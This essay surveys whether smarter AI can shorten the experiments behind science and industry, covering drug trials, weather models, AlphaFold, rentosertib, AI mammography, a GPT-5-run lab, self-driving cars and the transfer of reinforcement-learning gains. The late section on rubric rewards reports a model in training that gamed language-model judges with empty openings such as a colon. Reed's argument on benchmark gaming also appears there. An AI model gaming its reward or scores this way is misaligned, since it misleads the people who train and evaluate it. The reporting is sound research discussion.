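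They cite GPS satellites as an example of building something that works either way. The satellites, they say, carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't. Covering two possibilities is easy, but a drug developer who doesn't know which of 200 proteins causes a disease can't put 200 drugs into one pill.

### Shrinking the trial, stretching the forecast

The figure of 9,800 people per group holds only for one drug, one measure of success and one group of patients, and better thinking can change all three. For example, a drug could have a 2-point benefit overall because it raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 70% for one patient in ten and does nothing for the others. If researchers find a blood marker that identifies the patients who benefit, they need only about 90 people per group. They would have to screen about 1,800 people to find those 180, which is less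 than a tenth of the 19,600 needed for the original trial.

A less noisy measure also helps, because the number of patients needed is proportional to the square of the noise. Suppose researchers in a blood pressure trial can halve the noise by predicting part of the variation between patients from medical records. The trial then needs a quarter as many people.

Neither method shortens the wait for results. A trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years, even with fewer patients. A measurement at three months would be quicker, but researchers would first have to learn whether it predicts survival, which may require the long-term data they hoped to avoid waiting for. Thinking can therefore greatly reduce the number of patients needed, but it usually saves time only when a reliable early measure exists.

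The same ideas help much less with chaotic systems, because every improvement enters the formula through a logarithm. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that skilful weather forecasts based on past records alone would need about 10³⁰ years of data, and AI models trained on about 40 years now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the AI models learned how small, fast motions affect large weather systems without copying the rapid error growth that comes with those motions. The estimate was too high by a factor of more than 10²⁸, which shows the risk of treating one method's requirements as a limit on all methods.

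Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to search for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for dates in 2020. The adjusted conditions reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and some skill remained after 33 days. But the search used the weather that actually followed, which a real forecaster doesn't have, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find such conditions in time.

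Some of the improvement also came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), found that adjusting GraphCast itself, with the original starting conditions, helped about as much. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if both models' forecasts improved, which narrowed the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. The accepted changes are more likely to correct real measurement errors, though the method still relies on knowing the weather that followed.

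It is therefore unclear how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), researchers have not systematically examined whether AI models can reveal the true limits of prediction in complex systems. If the limit is near two weeks, a capable planner can still work around it. A pilot doesn't need to predict turbulence a week ahead if the plane can measure it and adjust. A farmer can plant a mixture of crops that does reasonably well in both wet and dry years.

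### Chollet's upper bound

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that intelligence has a limit. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. In March 2026, in posts quoted in economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, he called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly round.

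There is an upper bound on what any learner can extract from a given set of data, but we can't infer from this how much room is left above human intelligence. If people extract 80% of the useful information in their data, a perfect learner could extract only 1.25 times as much, but if they extract 1%, it could extract 100 times as much.

Chollet believes that people are fairly close to the bound. He accepts that machines will be faster and have better memory, but says that people can get most of these advantages from tools. The programmer Alex Towell disagrees in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, arguing that a notebook can store 500 variables but a person can still consider only a few of them together. His example is protein folding, which people worked on for decades with supercomputers before AlphaFold. A protein's shape depends on many parts acting on one another at once. Towell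 also argues that no learner is best at every kind of problem, so people could be close to the bound on problems like those their ancestors faced and far from it on others.

Towell accepted people's lead over AI on Chollet's tests as evidence of human efficiency. That lead had disappeared on ARC-AGI-3 by November 2026, at least on the adapted test setup. The result doesn't refute Chollet, because the leading models had a huge amount of training before the test. And because people can already complete every game in ARC-AGI-3, the test can't show how far a learner could surpass them.

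Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously and had raised a similar possibility a year earlier. He quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. He also quotes the essayist Clifford Sosin, who thinks of reasoning as filling the gaps between known facts. *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* summarises Sosin's conclusion that reasoning can go a long way in mathematics, coding and law but can't replace testing in biology or economics.

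Smith's newsletter then gives three reasons why AI could still raise productivity enormously:

- Companies can build more data centres and robots, so the supply of intelligence can grow even if each machine is no smarter than a person.
- AI could learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors using countless small tricks spread across its staff, and sensors could record such tricks for AI to combine and improve.
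- Some parts of nature may follow regular patterns that are too complicated for people to grasp but not chaotic. Smith calls these "cloud laws" and suggests that human language follows them.

Smith writes that if many cloud laws exist, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with ordinary tools can match AI at science. The AI weather models look like an example, since they found useful patterns in records that meteorologists had studied for decades. Smith's other two reasons are compatible with Chollet's bound. In the speed-up formula, more machines would allow more tests at once, and factory sensors would provide data that nobody had collected before.

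### How much unused information existing data hold

Most of these writers agree that experiments take time and that better thinking can make some of them unnecessary. They disagree about how much useful information existing data contains. The more it contains, the more experiments a smarter system can skip before it has to wait for new ones.

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* gives an extreme version of the optimistic view. In it, a civilisation of geniuses spends decades working out the physics of another universe from a few pictures that arrive ten years apart. He concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

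He acknowledged that one extra bit of data, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But 20 well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility out of a million, and a short video contains many millions of bits.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that most of those bits repeat one another. After 20 frames of a falling apple, the next one adds almost nothing. The video also lacks the key measurement, which is how strongly small objects attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds because of this attraction, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 18th century, but he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance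 and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

titotal illustrated the essay with one picture of an apple and another of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. A mind that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration, which is easier to defend. But a hypothesis that the data can't distinguish from its rivals is of little use to an engineer. titotal agrees that an AI could have discovered the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without the experiments.

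The historical cases support both sides because they differ in how much evidence was already available. The clues to CRISPR gene editing and Mercury's orbit were available for decades before anyone made full use of them. In particle physics, researchers don't yet have enough data to choose between the theories they have already proposed. For most diseases, nobody knows whether the existing data contains enough clues or more experiments are needed.

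Researchers could measure this more directly by training a model only on biology published before 2010 and seeing whether it proposes editing genes with CRISPR. They would have to keep all later hints out of the training data and count the bad proposals as well as the good one. If the model ranked the idea near the top of a short list, that would show the literature held useful information that biologists had missed. Someone would still have to test CRISPR in cells to find out whether it worked.

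## What medicine, laboratories and self-driving cars show

Protein research is a clear case of existing data containing more than people had learned from it. Biologists had been depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. After training on them, AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many other proteins almost as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. In drug development, cancer screening, laboratory chemistry and driving, researchers using AI still had to wait for real-world results, though how long they waited often depended on more than biology or physics.

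### Protein structure

The best evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Entrants receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the chain, so nobody can look up the answer. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

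where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70% within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89.5. Scores of about 90 are roughly as good as an experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold's median was 92.4, and in the hardest category it was 87.

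A program can compute this score in moments, but only because a laboratory has already measured the protein.

In 2022 DeepMind published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 times as many as AlphaFold had learned from. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. Researchers still measure a structure when an error of an ångström or two matters, as it can when they design a drug to fit a pocket in a protein. They also can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

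### An AI-designed drug

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has reached the stage where that question arises. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs and most patients die within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a target, and its generative models helped chemists design a molecule that blocks it.

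The table's dates up to 2024 come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase 3 patient in September 2026. The later dates are the company's plans, which Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate drug | About August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
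| Animal tests and first trials in healthy people | February 2021 to April 2023 | 26 |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Analysis, publication and planning | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3 trial, 320 patients | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 39 |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 |

The starting date is approximate. Insilico counts back 18 months from February 2021, to about August 2019, but its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company identified the target at the end of 2019.

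AI mainly shortened the stage in the first row. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time for that stage at three to five years, so Insilico saved 18 to 42 months. The whole programme should take 133 months. At the usual pace of discovery, with everything else unchanged, it would have taken 151 to 175 months, so AI made it 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Zhavoronkov said that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". By the speed-up formula, further gains in discovery would add little, because even a molecule found instantly would still have needed 115 months to reach approval.

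The results so far are promising but weak. The main measure of lung function is forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report that after 12 weeks this capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once. It had fallen by an average of 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6 ml) in the 17 patients on a placebo. The difference is about 119 ml, with a 95% margin of error of about 130 ml, so we can't rule out that the drug did nothing. This dose also had the best result of the three tested, which makes it more likely that luck played a part.

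The trial was mainly meant to check safety, and similar shares of patients in every group had side effects. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common treatment-related reasons for stopping. TNIK is only a good target if blocking it helps patients, and 18 people are too few to establish that. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, therefore overstates the result in writing that the trial answered the question of whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule for it.

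The phase 3 trial will treat each patient for 52 weeks and measure how fast lung function declines. But treatment accounts for less than a third of the trial's 39 months. Insilico expects to spend 26 months recruiting 320 patients at 47 centres in China, or about one patient per centre every four months.

Insilico calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, is further along. It also had to go through trials in patients, and American regulators should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

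### Breast cancer screening

AI can read a mammogram in seconds, but a clear result is correct only if no cancer appears afterwards. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system in a trial that enrolled 105,934 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each set of images there. For half of the women, the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them spot possible cancers. The other half had the usual double reading.

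According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), a 2023 analysis found that AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and a later one found that it had increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. Neither result showed whether the screening had missed fewer cancers. To find out, the researchers had to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. The interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman enrolled.

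| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported the 12% as an established reduction. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the trial did show this.

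More than 100,000 women were too few to reliably detect the difference because interval cancers are rare. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. By the sample-size formula used earlier for a weak drug, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A better mammogram reader would reduce that number only if it also prevented more of the interval cancers.

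The improvement in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), and it came from extra cancers found at screening. Dividing the cancers found at screening by the total gives

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Finding out whether AI screening saves lives would take a larger and much longer trial, because most women with breast cancer found by screening survive for many years.

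Another problem with the long follow-up is that the software changes before the results arrive. The trial tested a system that read mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and a hospital that buys the system now will probably get a newer version. That version may well be better, but nobody will have measured its interval cancer rate.

### Laboratories that run themselves

In laboratory chemistry, a result can arrive within a day, and robots can run many tests at once. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

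Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher figures, more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. Each reaction ran for about 20 hours, so testing the 29,527 recipes one at a time would have taken 67 years.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues. The cost per gram is

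cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The cost of a litre fell by about 23%, from $1,676 to roughly $1,280, and the yield rose by 27%, from 2.4 to 3.04 grams. Together these account for the 40% saving.

GPT-5's share of the saving is harder to determine. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract, and GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis software and Olsen and colleagues' paper. Performance then jumped, which Smith and colleagues attribute to these changes together. The comparison also uses the published figures for Olsen and colleagues' recipe, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the gap. And it doesn't show how well a standard search method would have done with the same robots and number of attempts.

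The score was easy to measure but did not always match the final goal. The robots worked with tiny reactions in plates, while the headline cost came from larger tubes that people tested by hand. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the smallest wells, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe did almost as well in tubes and more than twice as well in the wells, so the ranking depended on the container. The protein was chosen because it glows green and a machine can easily measure the brightness. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

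In a smaller experiment, *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compared a language model with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and tests where an improvement looks likely. Each method chose the next mixture of dyes for a robot to make, aiming to match a target pattern of light absorption. Across six campaigns of 48 mixtures each, the language model matched the targets in fewer attempts. Six campaigns are few for comparing two methods, and dyes favour a model that already contains information about how colours mix. Still, the experiment isolates the gain from choosing tests better on the same equipment, which the Ginkgo project could not do.

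The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the evidence from automated laboratories "bounded". People set the goal and supplied the tools, and there have been too few demonstrations to estimate how often something dangerous might happen. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a physical system can evaluate a proposed change only by running another experiment, however good the change is.

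### Self-driving cars and the speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the same is true of most useful work. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, because each improvement depends on lessons from real use. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan wrote, "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of self-driving cars with AlphaZero. In both cases, a better system produced better data, which improved the system further. AlphaZero went through this process in hours, while the cars took more than two decades.

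The essay also cites a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a hard limit on learning from experiments on people and organisations, because they think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't.

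Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned the claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with Narayanan published in April 2025. She mainly replied that skills may transfer. A company could train a system on games, code and simulations, where data are easy to get, and the system might then need far less practice at real work. She suggested that ten million attempts at video games might cut the number of real examples needed to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to 10,000.

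Narayanan agreed that this would count against the speed limit. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill developed entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A general assistant that could reliably book flights and send emails by 2026 would also have changed his mind considerably. But he added that data can be easy to collect even when mistakes are serious, a distinction Cotra had left out. He found AI research tools more useful than agents that shop on the web because a bad paragraph wastes only a minute of the reader's time, while a wrong purchase wastes money.

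Cotra also doubted that reliability has to come from large amounts of practice. She thought AI systems might lack one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once these abilities reached human level, the systems could become reliable at many tasks without long trial and error in each. Narayanan replied that he expected slow progress but that it was not logically necessary. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 supports Cotra's view on learning from few examples, though mistakes in those games do no harm.

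They also disagreed about business. Narayanan doubted that running a company successfully is a fixed skill, since success means beating rivals who can use the same AI. Cotra accepted this but said that people might then be unable to compete without handing their decisions to AI. So even if AI improves every firm's decisions, competition can cancel the advantage each firm would gain.

Self-driving cars have spread since the exchange. *Lab vs. Life* noted that Waymo, Google's sister company, did not yet offer rides on freeways or in snow. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in parts of California and Arizona in November 2025, and by early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The cars are no longer an experiment, but they took two decades to reach this point, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the past.

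They support it less well as a prediction, because the cars had to wait for two different things. One was learning to handle unusual situations, and transfer or better simulation could shorten that. The other was showing that the cars were safe. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as they are, the chance of no deaths in *m* million miles would be

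e^(−0.012m)

This falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. Even a perfect driver would therefore have to drive that far before its record alone showed, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than people. Cotra's argument doesn't shorten that distance, since a car trained entirely in simulation would face the same test.

A larger fleet would cover the same distance sooner. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 50 years, while 5,000 cars would take one year. Companies can also gain confidence much sooner by counting minor crashes, which are far more common, provided that fewer minor crashes also mean fewer deaths. A major software update partly restarts the count, because different software drove the earlier miles.

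### What moved and what did not

| Case | What became faster | Main reason | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | A prediction takes minutes, where a measurement could take years | Stored data and better learning from them | New measurements where small errors matter |
| Rentosertib | Finding a candidate: 18 months, usually 36 to 60 | Better choice of target and molecule, from stored data | Trials in patients |
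| Mammography | Reading: 44% less work for radiologists | A network trained on past images | Cancers that appear later |
| GPT-5's laboratory | Testing: 29,527 recipes in six months | Robots, with some help from better choices | Reactions, and people preparing materials |
| Self-driving | Collecting miles | Larger fleets | Rare crashes |

Stored data made the largest difference, in tasks where it already contained nearly everything required. Robots and fleets came next, because they let many slow trials run side by side. The dye experiment gives the clearest evidence that better thinking reduced the number of trials, but its task was very simple. All of these systems were far less capable than the minds Yudkowsky and Amodei imagine, so their results can't show how many trials such a mind could do without.

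Most of the waiting in these cases was not physically necessary. GPT-5's six rounds of 20-hour reactions needed five days, but the project took six months. The mammography trial needed two years of follow-up and took nearly five years to report. Each patient's treatment lasts 12 weeks in rentosertib's phase 2a trial and 52 weeks in its phase 3 trial, a total of about 15 months in a 133-month programme. The rest of the time goes to earlier safety tests, recruitment, analysis, planning and regulation.

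Some of that time protects patients, so an AI that rushed through it would do harm. But much of it depends on how many hospitals and staff take part. If Insilico's phase 3 trial had twice as many centres, each recruiting at the planned rate, it would enrol its patients in 13 months and report more than a year earlier, even if the AI were no better.

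## Whether gains on checkable tasks spread, and the case of AI research

Ajeya Cotra's reply to the speed limit depended on skills transferring from one kind of task to another. AI companies can already train models on enormous quantities of mathematics, code and games, so it matters a lot how far the gains carry over to work that no program can score.

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

Dario Amodei expects gains on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared training on checkable tasks with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, and improving at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from all sorts of web pages, collected by OpenAI from links on Reddit, and it began to do things nobody had trained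 it for. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data, though not very well.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same course. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He said they want enough variety for the model to handle tasks it has not seen. They aren't trying to cover every skill, just as they never tried to show GPT-2 every possible sentence.

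Dario Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like CRISPR or writing a novel. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, said this doubt suggested a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei replied that he was almost certain, because he said gains were already spreading from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. If he is wrong, he expects the gains to spread partially rather than not at all.

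The comparison with GPT-2 leaves out a difference in how much work it takes to broaden training. In pretraining, a language model is scored on how well it predicts the next word. That scoring works automatically for any text, so OpenAI could broaden the training by collecting more pages. In reinforcement learning, each new kind of task needs its own starting conditions and scoring method. Patel pointed out that some companies exist just to teach models to use particular programs, such as the messaging app Slack. That would be a strange investment if models were about to learn such skills on the job.

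More reinforcement learning has not always brought sudden gains, either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that a large increase might make progress very fast in 2025, especially on easily checked programming tasks. By August, the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, but there had been no very large jump. Developers train models directly on software tasks, so this is better evidence about the pace of training than about transfer.

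### Reed's case for practice in the real world

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep raising its benchmark scores without becoming much more capable in the outside world. He calls his claims bombastic, but the argument's premises can be tested separately.

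Reed's first premise is that getting good at most things requires practice. Language models outscored law graduates on the bar exam long before the models could practise law, and Reed says they still lost consistently at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single observed failure. If capability came from one general ability, Reed would expect fewer such gaps and less need to fix them one at a time.

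The premise is probably right about how most skills have developed so far, but the leading models' rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 don't fit it well. Their developers may have trained them on similar puzzles, but the models still had to work out each new game from a limited number of moves, which is much closer to general learning than to practising one game.

Reed's second premise is that the data for most practice do not exist. Because code is text, programmers have left an enormous record of programming itself, while most other work has left only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games, and writes that there is no GitHub (the site where programmers store and share code) for raising money from investors or negotiating with a militia. He therefore rejects the hope that models will overcome the problem by learning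 more from less data, because even a huge improvement in sample efficiency is useless when there are no relevant data. He also questions the record of efficiency improvements, citing analysts who attribute most of language models' gains to better data rather than better algorithms.

Zero is too low, because advice and descriptions can rule out bad ideas before any practice begins, as they do for a person who reads about a job before starting it. Suppose a salesperson has a million possible approaches, only one of which suits a particular client, and can narrow them down with well-chosen yes-or-no questions. With no prior knowledge, she needs about 20 questions. If general knowledge has already excluded all but 1,000 approaches, she needs about ten. Reed is right that she still needs some, since a guess among 1,000 will nearly always be wrong. But halving the number of trials is valuable when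 each one takes a month.

Recordings can also supply more than Reed says they can. Dreamer 4 could learn the effects of actions in Minecraft mostly from video. EfficientZero improved on MuZero entirely through a better algorithm, with the same amount of play, so the record on efficiency looks stronger in games than in language models.

Reed's third premise is that simulation can't fill the gap, for two reasons. First, a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task if it never sees the real outcome. An automatic test of whether a model could become president, for example, would be no substitute for an election. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act, a point he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by buying or not buying, so nobody can collect their choices about a new product before it goes on sale. Reed illustrates this with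 Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

The Diplomacy programs support Reed here, because DORA had a perfect simulator of the rules but couldn't use it to predict which plans people would choose. But people's reactions are often partly predictable. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict how people would respond in 70 American survey experiments, given the study materials. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were no worse for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. Survey answers are easier to predict than spending. A rival's next move is harder to predict than either, because the rival is also trying to be unpredictable, so Reed's premise is strongest where the other side adapts.

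The argument also applies to people. Human founders can't know a market's preferences before the market exists, yet some need far fewer attempts than others. We can conclude from the argument that an AI would need contact with customers, but not whether it would need five launches or a thousand.

### Learning quickly on arrival

Automated researchers could bypass all three premises by developing a system that knows little about most jobs but learns extremely fast, then deploying it to learn them. People cope with new jobs in much the same way. Amodei told Patel that models were already very good at adapting within a single long session, in which they can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words).

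Reed replies that researchers could not build such a learner in isolation because, unlike evolution, they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. This is the least convincing part of his argument, because researchers can test learners on games and simulated tasks they have not seen, as ARC-AGI-3 does. Researchers can also hide part of an old dataset and measure how few examples a method needs to predict the hidden part.

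The researchers can't easily use this approach to test learning from feedback that is late, noisy and expensive. In a game, a player learns within seconds that a key didn't fit the door. A manager who changes a company's prices may wait a year for the effect and then be unable to separate it from the effect of the wider economy. A method tuned on fast, clear feedback might handle such cases badly, and the researchers wouldn't find out until they tried it on one.

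Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but will depend on wide use. His argument therefore counts much more against a secret takeoff than against a fast one. According to Amodei, large banks and drug companies were already adopting Anthropic's coding system faster than they usually adopt new technology. If customers agree to share what happens when they use such systems, the missing practice data may accumulate quickly, at least for office work.

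### What transfer experiments have found

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. The team then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, from their own attempts, also improved in other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often became worse at general tasks. The training method can therefore determine whether a skill spreads.

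In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the spread of gains also depends on the field being tested. They assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. Models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on a different field, but they needed training in logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables to improve much at those. The first three fields are common in the text models first learn from, and the other three are rarer. One reading is that gains from reinforcement learning spread well when the training can draw on knowledge the model already has, which would fit both Amodei's optimism and Reed's complaint about missing data.

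Both experiments tested transfer from one checkable field to another, because the researchers needed to score the results. The results don't show whether the gains extend to work that nobody can score automatically. Both experiments also used models that are small by current standards.

METR, the non-profit that had maintainers review AI-written code, has also tried to measure judgement. Its latest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new tests of AI systems in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

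The trend was better than those results suggest. METR rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with finding no useful designs, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Still, judgement improved over a year in which most training was on things a program could check. This is roughly what we would expect from partial transfer, but training on judgement directly could also explain it.

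### Written criteria in place of a checker

Developers don't have to rely on transfer if they can find some way of scoring the harder work. One method is to write down what a good answer should contain and have another language model judge each item. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. A rubric might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 2 for a question about how long the pain has lasted, and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores 6/8, or 0.75.

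In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medicine and science. On HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from criteria written by doctors, their best version scored roughly 30% higher than one trained on a judge's single overall mark. Splitting a vague judgement into small questions evidently makes it more reliable. But the training reward and the test score were both based on criteria, and neither measured patients' health, so the score had become easy to compute without anyone showing that it reflected patients' health.

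Using a language model as the judge also introduces new weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that several judges often accepted answers that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". They noticed this because a model in training had stopped solving problems and started producing such openings. Adding examples of empty answers to the judge's training largely fixed the fault. The fault was easy to find because a colon is obviously not a solution. A persuasive but mistaken business plan would be much harder to spot, and training would favour it in the same way.

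### The parts of AI research that a program can score

AI research is the most important case for takeoff, because progress there could speed up further progress. It includes both checkable and uncheckable work.

| Task | How researchers judge it | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Make code faster without changing its output | Tests and a timer | Seconds to minutes |
| Lower the prediction error of a small model | An automatic score on held-out data | Minutes to hours |
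| Confirm that the improvement holds in a large model | A long training run | Weeks or months |
| Combine several improvements | Further long runs, since they may interfere | Weeks or months |
| Decide what to study next | Judgement, then later results | Months or years |

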